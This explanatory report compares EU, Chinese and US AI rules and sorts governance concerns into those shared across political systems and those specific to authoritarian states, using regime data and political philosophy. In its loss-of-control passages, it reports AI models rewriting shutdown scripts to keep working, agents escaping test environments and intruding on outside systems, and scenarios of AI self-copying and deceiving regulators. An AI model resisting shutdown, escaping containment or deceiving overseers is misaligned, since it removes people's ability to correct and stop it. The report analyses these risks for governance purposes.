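# Which AI governance concerns are shared across political systems and which are specific to authoritarian states

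## What is being sorted and whose rules are compared

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, executive orders and voluntary commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. States with all kinds of political systems now practise it. Some of the harms they regulate against would concern any government, while others concern only governments that rule in a particular way. This report covers how to tell the two apart, using the rules of the European Union, China and the United States as examples.

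In China, both kinds of concern come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and AI services. In September 2026 it guided the drafting of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The framework includes the principle that AI must always stay under human control. Two weeks earlier, a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, had warned about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported. The CAC also leads the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures, China's binding 2023 rules for chatbots and other generative AI open to the public. Under Article 4, these services may not "incite subversion of state power", call for the overthrow of the socialist system or damage the national image, according to the law firm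 Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

A shared concern is a harm that a government of any kind has its own reasons to prevent, and a regime-specific concern is one that exists because of how a country is ruled. An AI system that nobody can stop is a shared concern, because the governments of Canada and Brazil have their own reasons to fear it. Protecting a socialist system from chatbots is a regime-specific concern, because neither country has such a system to protect.

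### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Most of the candidates for shared concerns fall under three headings.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. An everyday example is a fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing scam. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, also includes blackmail, fake intimate images, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The evidence varies widely between these types of misuse. Many individual scams are documented, but nobody has good figures on how common they are. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons.

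An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails or that someone wrongly relies on. For example, a person might ask a chatbot about a symptom and accept its misleading medical advice, a case that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, draws from the same survey. The person's reliance on the system matters as much as the system's failure. In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors when doing so took extra effort, and also when they already had a favourable view of AI.

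Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an office assistant program might be ordered to shut down but rewrite the shutdown script and continue its task. TC260 cites industry reports of models that did this. Because writers use the term for anything from such a glitch to human extinction, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

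The grades help because the disagreement is partly about what "loss of control" means. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path back, and on evidence up to December 2025 they judged that existing systems could not yet cause this. Milder cases have since occurred outside the laboratory. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a British government test environment. These incidents give the milder sense of the term an American and a Chinese example, but loss of control in the strict sense remains a forecast because neither account describes a system that people could not bring back under control.

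Events are sorted by whether anyone wanted the harm and whether anyone could have stopped the system, not by the kind of damage. For example, a hospital network outage is misuse if a criminal told an AI agent to attack the network, and an accident if a technician trusted an agent's faulty code. It is loss of control if an agent with an innocent task broke in without being told to and then evaded every attempt to stop it.

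The argument that all three are shared is that fraudsters rob people in dictatorships and democracies alike, and an AI system that nobody can stop would obey neither kind of government. There is some evidence that experts, at least, see it this way. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, the EU and Japan, nominated advisers to the panel behind the survey by Bengio and colleagues. This support is modest, because the panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, and the United States is missing from the published list of nominating governments. Experts from very different states can evidently discuss the risks in the same terms, but this doesn't show what their governments will do about them.

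### Information control

Information control is state power over what people may publish, read or be told, including by AI systems. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, are a clear example, both in the content they ban and in the services they cover. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company or university that builds generative AI and uses it in-house is exempt, however powerful the system. Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

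Consumer protection could explain why the rules cover only services offered to the public, since those are the services consumers use. It is much harder to explain the term "social mobilization" that way, because it refers to a service's power to mobilize crowds. A tool that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time harms consumers but has no such power.

Still, some information controls are shared across political systems. The same Article 4 that protects the socialist system also bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, and many democracies have laws against both. Political censorship also occurs in democracies. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, found that it is the most common tactic of governments that are making their countries less democratic, used by 32 of 44. They place Slovenia, which they still class as a democracy, among the worst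 offenders of the past decade. Classifying a speech restriction therefore requires asking whom it protects, and a rule that protects rulers from criticism is regime-specific wherever it appears.

### Two meanings of "specific to authoritarian states"

When people call an AI concern specific to authoritarian states, they may mean something these governments fear or something others fear from them. The ban on subversive chatbots reflects the first kind, a government's fear of dissent. Worries about AI-powered surveillance and repression are the second kind. The two conflict, because a camera network that can identify a protester in a crowd eases the government's fear and is what its critics are afraid of.

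From here on, a *concern of* authoritarian governments is something they fear, and a *concern about* them is something others fear from them. This report separates the two because an argument that is sound for one often fails for the other. For example, a democracy has no reason to help a ruling party suppress criticism, but it may have strong reasons to worry about what that party does with AI.

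Authoritarian governments have many concerns that don't come from being authoritarian. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Any minister responsible for power grids could have written the same about a rival country's models. TC260 also lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. That concern is specific to China's place in the chip trade, and a democratic China under the same controls would presumably share it.

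Democracies also have concerns specific to their kind of regime. Kalniņa and Noyes point out in *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI* that the first article of the EU's AI Act lists protecting democracy and the rule of law among the Act's aims. A closed one-party state has no competitive elections for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to distort. Kalniņa and Noyes also argue that AI threatens both democracies and autocracies, but democracies more. They may be right, but they examine only democratic governments and don't compare them with autocracies. The CAC's rules suggest that at least one autocracy takes the threat to its own order seriously.

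### How political scientists classify regimes

An authoritarian state, for present purposes, is one without free, competitive elections and with few independent checks on its rulers. Both halves of that definition come in degrees. The largest attempt to measure them is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and the freedoms around them with the checks on executive power. A companion measure cuts the same data into four types, which Nord and colleagues define and count as follows for the end of 2025:

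| Regime type | What defines it | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic freedoms absent | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections exist, but freedoms and fairness fall short | 57 | Hungary, India, Russia |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; satisfactory freedom of speech and association | 56 | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
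| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Germany, Japan, Sweden |

That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could put them on either side. The true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. The scores also rest on expert judgement, and V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but has not officially endorsed the four-way typology. The types are best treated as convenient labels for ranges on a scale.

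China sits near the bottom of that scale, and its classification is the same across the margin of error. The other two rule-makers are harder to classify. The AI Act applies in Hungary, which V-Dem classed as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, so EU rules do not apply only to democracies. The United States' score on the index fell by 24 per cent in a single year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. Nord and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to weaker checks on the president, especially from Congress, while elections held steady. They therefore reclassified the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy, but noted that it could still belong in the higher class.

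V-Dem classified the United States as a liberal democracy in 2023, when it issued its main AI order, but as an electoral democracy by the start of 2026. Anyone who uses "the US approach" as the democratic side of a comparison should therefore say which year they mean.

### The three rulebooks

Each of the three powers governs AI through several instruments rather than a single rulebook, and only some of these instruments are legally binding.

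The EU has a binding regulation, the AI Act, and a Code of Practice that tells makers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) how to meet their duties under the Act. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) recount in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that the Act began as a product-safety law, to which the European Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda. Under one of the Code's commitments, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies decide whether to develop or release a model based on whether its large-scale risks are acceptable.

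In China, the Interim Measures are the binding rules. TC260's technical standards rank below them, followed by the three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. One of those standards is translated in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law-firm note by Mark (2024), describes the Framework's first edition as non-binding guidance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the second edition as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. These documents seem to be good evidence of what informed people around the government worry about, but much weaker evidence of what any company must do.

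American rules depend heavily on who is president. Chun and colleagues count more than 100 tasks for federal bodies in the Biden administration's order of October 2023. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and his own orders that year put more weight on innovation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that an order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models before release. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. California has its own law, SB 53, which Kalniņa and Noyes call the first US state law to place transparency, safety and accountability duties on certain developers of the most advanced models.

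| Instrument | Date | Issuer | Legal force and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Binding law; duties start in stages |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission, from a draft by independent experts | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act |
| China's Interim Measures | Issued July 2023, in force 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other bodies | Binding; in force |
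| China's generative AI safety standard | 2025 | Standards authorities, from a TC260 draft | Recommended national standard |
| China's Framework 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | September 2024, 2025, 2026 | TC260 | Non-binding; 3.0 is the current edition |
| US executive order 14110 | October 2023 | President Biden | Rescinded January 2025 |
| US executive orders of 2025 and 2026 | 2025; June and September 2026 | President Trump | Direct federal agencies |
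| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | State of California | Binding state law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | White House and AI companies | Voluntary |

Comparisons most often ignore the last column. The AI Act is a law and Framework 3.0 is advice, so contrasting them shows that difference in legal status rather than a difference between Europe and China. It is fairer to compare the AI Act with the Interim Measures, and the Code of Practice with the Framework. Even these pairs are rough, because the Code is tied to a statute that regulators can enforce and the Framework is not.

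### Four views and the questions that divide them

Some analysts hold that shared risks are distinct enough from regime-specific concerns for governments to handle them separately. Others reply that in China, safety and political security (the official term for the safety of the party's rule, the political system and its ideology) are too entangled in language and institutions to separate. Another objection is that regime type is the wrong dividing line, since democracies restrict speech too and a state's wealth, industry and rivalries may explain its AI rules better. Some also argue that authoritarian power over AI is itself a risk to everyone, and that a list of shared risks without it omits one of the largest.

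These views differ on four questions of fact. How much do the risks named in EU, Chinese and US rules overlap? Which of those rules are binding, and who tests and enforces them? Which rules both protect the public and control information? And can rival governments cooperate on the shared risks while still disputing the rest?

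## The case for separating shared risks from regime-specific concerns

On the simplest of the four views, governments can handle the shared risks separately from the rest of their AI rules, whatever they think of each other's politics. The argument has three steps.

Some harms, like the scams and runaway systems described earlier, affect people no matter who governs them. If a chatbot helps a novice make a dangerous virus, a democratic government and an authoritarian one would both have a crisis to manage, so each has its own reasons to prevent the harm, even if it cares little about the victims.

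Autocrats also have a self-interested reason to worry about losing control of AI. An autocrat's power depends on officials, soldiers and companies carrying out orders. An AI system that ignores orders takes away some of that power, and one that gathers money and computers for itself becomes a rival. An autocrat may have more to lose than an elected government, which expects to hand over power some day.

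Chinese official texts partly support this step. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, by the Singapore news outlet CNA, the first edition of TC260's Framework, from September 2024, included a scenario in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle of "preventing loss of control" to threats to human survival. These passages describe humanity losing control, not the party. That the party also fears for its own position is an inference, but a plausible one given how alert it is to human rivals.

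If both steps hold, governments can agree on a rule while disagreeing about why they want it. Suppose the rule requires every powerful AI system to have a working off switch. One government may want the switch to protect its citizens and another to protect its hold on power, but engineers from both countries can test whether it works. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) cite a Cold War precedent in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, and neither had to approve of the other's political system to do so.

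### Who holds this view

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance research group in Beijing and Singapore. He said in the same CNA story that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" and that the difference is in "how risks are framed and prioritised". But experts can agree while their governments distrust each other. That same week, the state newspaper China Daily called American AI executives' calls to slow development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

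Scientists from both countries have gone further than Tse by jointly naming particular dangers. Through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial talks, they signed a statement at Ditchley in England calling for coordinated global action on AI risks. In a later statement from Beijing, they set "red lines" for AI systems, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Either behavior would worry any government that relies on regulators. However, like the expert advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, the signatories cannot bind their governments.

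ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues make the same case in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which draws on a workshop of European and East Asian scholars. They suggest that agreements to avoid threats may be an easier place to start than other topics, because "safety and security are fundamental to human cultures worldwide". They also think that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between regions than people suppose. However, they write about differences in culture, which do not always match differences in regime type. Japan and South Korea, for example, are East Asian democracies. They also expect deep disagreement to remain over how the individual, society and the state relate to each other, and a regime-specific concern would fall within that disagreement.

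### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The idea that people can share a rule without sharing its justification is much older than AI policy. Writers on AI most often cite the version in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, by the American philosopher John Rawls (1987). Rawls asked how citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies can live stably under one constitution. He answered that each group can support the same political principles from within its own doctrine. A believer may accept basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, while a follower of Kant or Mill may accept them because he values individual freedom. A third person may accept them simply as good political principles, without any wider doctrine. Rawls calls this agreement an overlapping consensus.

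Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it benefits from it. The typical example is a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. The difference is whether each side would still support the principle if it became the stronger one. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would not have, because each thought that a ruler should suppress the other's faith. Any toleration between them would have ended once one side was strong enough.

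By this standard, a deal between Washington and Beijing on AI would almost certainly be a modus vivendi. Rawls designed the stronger idea, overlapping consensus, for constitutional democracies and left relations between states for later work. People who speak of an overlapping consensus among rival governments are therefore claiming more than they need to, because the case for separating shared risks requires only a rule that both sides have reason to keep.

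The test is still useful, because it suggests that some shared concerns would support more durable agreements than others. Suppose one country pulls far ahead in AI. It would have a new reason to break an agreement against AI-enabled cyberattacks, because it would win. But it would still need a rule that developers must be able to stop their own systems, because a system that nobody can stop threatens its owner first. The leader might take more risks to stay ahead, but it still wouldn't want an uncontrollable system. So agreements on loss of control should survive a shift in power better than agreements on the kinds of misuse that governments also practise.

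In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that judges, who often disagree about justice in general, can still decide cases through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they settle on a result and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper theory open. Outside courts, people can likewise vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

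The reverse also happens, when people accept the same principle but disagree about what it requires. In Sunstein's example, people who all think murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Much AI diplomacy produces this kind of agreement. Almost any government can sign a declaration that AI should remain under human control, and then decide for itself what counts as control. The understanding between the United States and China that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons is closer to the agreement on particulars that Sunstein had in mind, because it sets a specific limit on a specific decision.

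However, a court must reach a decision that binds the losing side, whereas rival states can walk away, and no judge settles what a rule means when they disagree. Rawls saw a version of this problem even within one country. He thought an agreement on justice was worthless unless people also agreed on how to weigh evidence about whether anyone had met it. Two governments would likewise need to agree on what counts as proof that an AI model has escaped control, as well as on the rule against letting it escape.

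### What happens when the theory moves to AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) asks which principles should guide AI when people hold different moral views, and considers an overlapping consensus on human rights as one answer. People have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions to defend human rights. Support is wide for duties not to harm people but much weaker for more demanding duties, such as providing them with goods and services. This suggests that a list of shared concerns is possible if it is short.

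Gabriel also draws on a survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed, however, on what these principles meant, who they applied to and how to implement them. Gabriel does not object to parties supporting a principle for different reasons, but here they were using the same words for different things, so Gabriel concluded that talk of a consensus might be premature. An argument for separating shared risks therefore has to show that governments mean the same thing by a rule, which is harder than showing that they use the same words.

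In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) adapted Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements to a dispute between AI policy researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more powerful future systems. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Both conditions plausibly hold between democratic and authoritarian governments too. But the two groups of researchers mostly lived in similar societies and wanted similar politics, which matters a great deal for one of the paper's examples. Stix and Maas call rules against AI-enabled disinformation a natural area for the two groups to cooperate, but it would be one of the worst areas for a democracy and a one-party state, because each would want to know who decides what is false.

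They acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it may break down suddenly when a new case comes up, and may cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. It may also be too vague to act on. They give the example of agreeing that developers should ensure "responsible AI development", which is vague, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests is usable.

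ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer a related objection from the philosopher Wong, who argued that norms with several different justifications may become so "thin" that they lose their moral content. They reply that a norm is more secure when several traditions support it, because it can survive a change in one of them. That seems right when each tradition actually supports the norm. Their evidence that states can agree on norms for different reasons is less convincing. They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it shows agreement among governments that had little to give up.

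### Three questions for sorting a rule

Together, these ideas suggest a way to sort AI rules. The three questions below are a synthesis of them and not an established standard.

1. Who suffers the harm that the rule is meant to prevent?
2. Would a government of the opposite kind adopt the rule for its own reasons?
3. Does the rule still make sense if you delete every reference to the rulers' standing?

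The first question is whether the harm falls on patients, customers or bystanders, or on the people in power. It is the easiest question to answer but also the easiest to manipulate, because a government can describe almost any threat to itself as a threat to the public.

The second question matters most because it comes closest to the definition of a shared concern. The opposite kind of government is a democratic one for a Chinese rule and an authoritarian one for a European rule. The words "for its own reasons" exclude a country that copies a rule to please a trading partner. It also helps to check whether such a government has already written a similar rule, because imagining what a foreign government would want involves guesswork.

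Deleting references to the rulers also guards against a different mistake, treating a rule as political just because its language is. Chinese officials explained the Interim Measures in answers to journalists, which a police website reproduced as Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. The first reason they gave was to carry out the instructions of Xi Jinping and the decisions of the party's Central Committee. Deleting that leaves a list of ordinary problems: false information, violations of personal data rights, poor data security, and discrimination.

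That list also shows why a government's stated reasons can't settle the matter. It leaves out subversion, even though subversion appears near the top of the rules themselves.

### Article 4 of the Interim Measures, clause by clause

Article 4 sets out what a generative AI service in China must and must not do. It has five numbered items, and the first contains so many bans that it needs splitting up. The table applies the three questions to the English text in AGORA, with an elected government as the opposite kind.

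| Clause | Who suffers the harm? | Would an elected government adopt it for its own reasons? | Does it make sense without the rulers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1: uphold socialist values; no incitement to subversion or to overturning the socialist system | The ruling party and its system | No, except against violence | No | Regime-specific |
| Item 1: no harm to the nation's image | The state's reputation | No | No | Regime-specific |
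| Item 1: no incitement to separatism; no undermining of national unity or social stability | The state, sometimes the public | Only in a narrower form | Yes | Mixed |
| Item 1: no promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred | Victims of attacks and abuse | Yes, in many countries | Yes | Shared |
| Item 1: no fake and harmful information | People who believe it, sometimes officials | Only in a narrower form | Yes | Mixed |
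| Item 2: prevent discrimination | People whom the system treats worse | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Item 3: respect intellectual property and trade secrets; no monopolies or unfair competition | Authors, inventors and rival companies | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Item 4: protect others' health, privacy, personal information and reputation | Individuals | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Item 5: improve transparency, accuracy and reliability | Users | Yes | Yes | Shared |

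The clause on socialist values is the most clearly regime-specific, because removing the socialist system from a ban on overturning it leaves nothing to enforce. Subversion is slightly harder to classify, since democracies also punish people who incite an armed attack on the government. A ban limited to violence would count as shared, but Article 4 has no such limit, so a chatbot that argued for peaceful multiparty elections could break it.

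Item 2 requires AI providers to guard against discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession and health, from the choice of training data onwards. An elected government could adopt this almost word for word. But the rule binds the companies that provide AI services, not the police. It would not prevent the tracking of Uighur Muslims, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues list among the most controversial uses of AI. A rule can reflect a shared concern while other governments still have good reason to worry about the state that wrote it.

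Fair competition passes all three questions, even though it doesn't fit under misuse, accident or loss of control. A company that uses its control over data to crush competitors harms businesses under any political system that allows private business. The shared part of AI governance therefore includes a good deal of ordinary commercial law, which someone looking only for catastrophes would miss.

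Item 4 protects people's physical and mental health, privacy and reputation. The protection of reputation is the easiest to misuse. The concern is shared if a private citizen uses the clause against a chatbot that invents a criminal record for her. But if a minister uses it against a chatbot that repeats a true story about a bribe, the answer to the first question changes and the concern is no longer shared.

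Any user would welcome the duty in item 5 to make answers more accurate. But it can conflict with item 1, because an accurate answer about a political subject may also harm the nation's image. Providers must satisfy both, and Article 4 has no rule for choosing between them.

Article 4 of the Interim Measures contains both kinds of concern, sometimes within a single numbered item. Most of the article is not about censorship, but its first line goes beyond ordinary consumer protection, so neither label fits the Measures as a whole. It therefore makes sense to sort the concerns clause by clause.

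### The same questions in Europe and California

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for those in sensitive uses, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to a summary by the European Commission, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and they should be aware that they may rely on it too much. The requirement will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

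A similar Chinese policy is good evidence that a government of the opposite kind would want this. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). CNA reported that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final say over decisions. The details differ, but European and Chinese engineers would have similar tasks.

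The purpose of Article 14 is only partly shared, however. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. Every government has reasons to care about health and safety. But fundamental rights include rights against the government itself, such as free expression, and authoritarian rulers have little reason of their own to protect those. This part of Article 14 is therefore regime-specific, like the Act's aim of protecting democracy.

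California's SB 53 gives a cleaner result. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts from the scale of the harm, which a California State Assembly committee analysis puts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The law also counts damage of about a billion dollars. The definition then names things a model might do, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, or evading the control of its developer or user.

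The definition does not depend on how California is governed. The victims could be anyone, and it contains no reference to rulers that would need to be deleted. The part about evading control closely resembles the scenario that TC260 published a year before California passed its law.

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it extends protections for whistleblowers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. These remedies work best where journalists, courts and voters can act on what they learn. A one-party state might want the same information but insist that it go only to the regulator. It therefore helps to ask the three questions separately about the harm and the remedy. Governments that agree on the harm could still exchange test results or incident warnings, even if neither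 would copy the other's law.

### When the answers conflict

One objection is that the three questions can have different answers, so whoever sorts the concerns can pick the answer they like. Article 4's ban on "fake and harmful information" is a good test of this objection because the answers for it are split roughly evenly.

The people who suffer are mostly those who believe the information, such as a family that flees a flood invented by a chatbot, which suggests a shared concern. The third question also suggests one, since the clause never mentions the rulers. But an elected government with independent courts would probably want a narrower rule, such as a ban on fraud or false emergency warnings. It would have trouble defending a general power to punish falsehoods, because its opponents could use that power after the next election. Under the Chinese wording, an official could call an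 embarrassing report about a local bank both fake and harmful.

The objection is right that no formula settles such a case. Taking a majority of the three answers would label the clause as shared and hide the feature that makes it dangerous. A better approach is to record all three answers, mark the clause as mixed, and note which question made it hard to classify. The next step is to split the clause by use, if possible, putting false flood warnings on the shared list and embarrassing reports about officials on the regime-specific one. The note should also name the evidence that would settle the rest, in this case a record of whom the regulator punishes and for what. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and on chatbots need the same treatment.

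Some clauses can't be split into shared and regime-specific parts because their wording leaves everything to the official who applies them. For purposes of cooperation, it is safer to count such clauses as regime-specific. A democracy that wrongly leaves out a shared concern loses one topic for talks and can return to it with narrower wording, but if it wrongly includes a political concern, it may end up helping another government silence its critics.

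## The case that safety and political security cannot be separated

Sorting rules clause by clause works only if a technical clause means the same thing in China as in the EU, which some analysts doubt. They argue that when the Chinese state calls an AI system safe, it means, among other things, that the system does not threaten the party, so a foreign government that adopts the state's safety vocabulary also takes on some of its politics.

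If a chatbot gave an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, a Canadian tester would see nothing wrong. In China the answer could break the Interim Measures, so the developer would treat it as a safety failure and train the model not to give it, using the same methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb. If Canada and China agreed to share methods for reducing unsafe answers, Canada would be helping China suppress both kinds of answer.

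Diplomatic texts already combine safety with political security. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed using AI to spread disinformation and, in the same sentence, to interfere in other countries' social systems. A government that endorses the sentence because it dislikes disinformation also endorses the part about social systems. Under that part, a foreign chatbot that argues for free elections could count as interference. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes the argument most bluntly, calling key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

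### What anquan covers

Part of the case rests on the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety, roughly protection from accidents, and security, roughly protection from enemies. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on engineering terms, says the word has to cover AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity, information security and the functional safety of machines. The paper proposes a separate word for security, *anbaoxing*, based on a term for guarding people and institutions.

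Anquan is also the second half of the Chinese terms for political security and ideological security, a connection English readers can't see. Translating it as "safety" loses the sense of protection against enemies and makes TC260's Framework look like a manual for reliable engineering, while "security" loses the sense of preventing accidents and makes it look like an intelligence agency's document. The Framework's official English title uses "Safety", but the law-firm note on its first edition uses "Security". The newsletter *ChinAI #343* uses "safety/security", which is clumsy but accurate.

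The choice of translation can mislead researchers too. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese AI policy texts, lists anquan first in its table of Chinese terms, with 196 uses, and translates it only as "safety". Readers of the English column would think that Chinese policy centres on safety as the word is used in California. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the word's ambiguity often blurs different kinds of risk in Chinese debates about AI.

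A translation can also lose political content for other reasons. On 1 September 2026 the CAC official Wang Lihong accused some countries of using their advantage in training data for "values infiltration", according to 光明网's Chinese report *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Global Times' English report *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* described these countries as merely promoting their own values.

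Still, the word's ambiguity is weak evidence that safety and political security cannot be separated. Spanish also uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, and that doesn't show that Argentina regulates AI to protect a ruling party. Languages with two words don't always keep the ideas apart either. Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. An ambiguous word makes it easier for a government to merge the two aims, but the motive has to come from something else.

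### The doctrine of overall national security

In China that motive comes from official doctrine. Xi Jinping set out the "overall national security concept", also translated as "holistic", in April 2014. It extends national security beyond defense and espionage to fields including the economy, culture, technology and the environment, and ranks them. Article 3 of the 2015 National Security Law makes the people's security the purpose of national security work, political security its root, economic security its base, and military, cultural and social security its safeguards.

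That wording puts the people first, so a Chinese official could fairly object to the claim that the party simply puts itself ahead of them. But the law's definition of national security starts with the state's hold on political power, before sovereignty and the people's welfare. The reasoning is that every other kind of security depends on the party staying in charge, because a government that has fallen can't protect a power grid. If so, there is never a trade-off between protecting the party and protecting the public.

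Elected governments also want to stay in power, but when one loses an election, its officials hand over the power grid to their successors, and people don't generally regard that as a breach of national security.

The doctrine covers almost every field, so officials can bring any AI risk under it. The risk then ranks below political security, which the doctrine treats as fundamental. In an article that David Cowhig translated in 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, first calls for China to apply the doctrine "unwaveringly" and then discusses AI's dangers.

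### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's ministry is China's civilian intelligence service, and political security is one of its duties. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine the CAC manages. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes it as the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. The table lists the article's six risks in their original order. The classifications in the last column are this report's judgements, not Chen's, and are based on the three sorting questions.

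| Order | Risk | Chen's examples | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread political rumours | Mostly regime-specific |
| 2 | Stronger cyberattacks | US models that find software flaws in bulk | Shared |
| 3 | Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies' data mining; Chinese users entering sensitive data into foreign AI | Shared |
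| 4 | Technological monopoly | Export controls, trade blacklists, closed-source models | Specific to China's position in the industry |
| 5 | Disruption of social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability | Mostly shared |
| 6 | Changes in warfare | AI targeting in the US-Israeli war on Iran | Shared |

The order in which Chen listed the threats supports the view that politics comes first. He wrote that hostile forces using generative AI directly threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, and only then turned to cyberattacks, where he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

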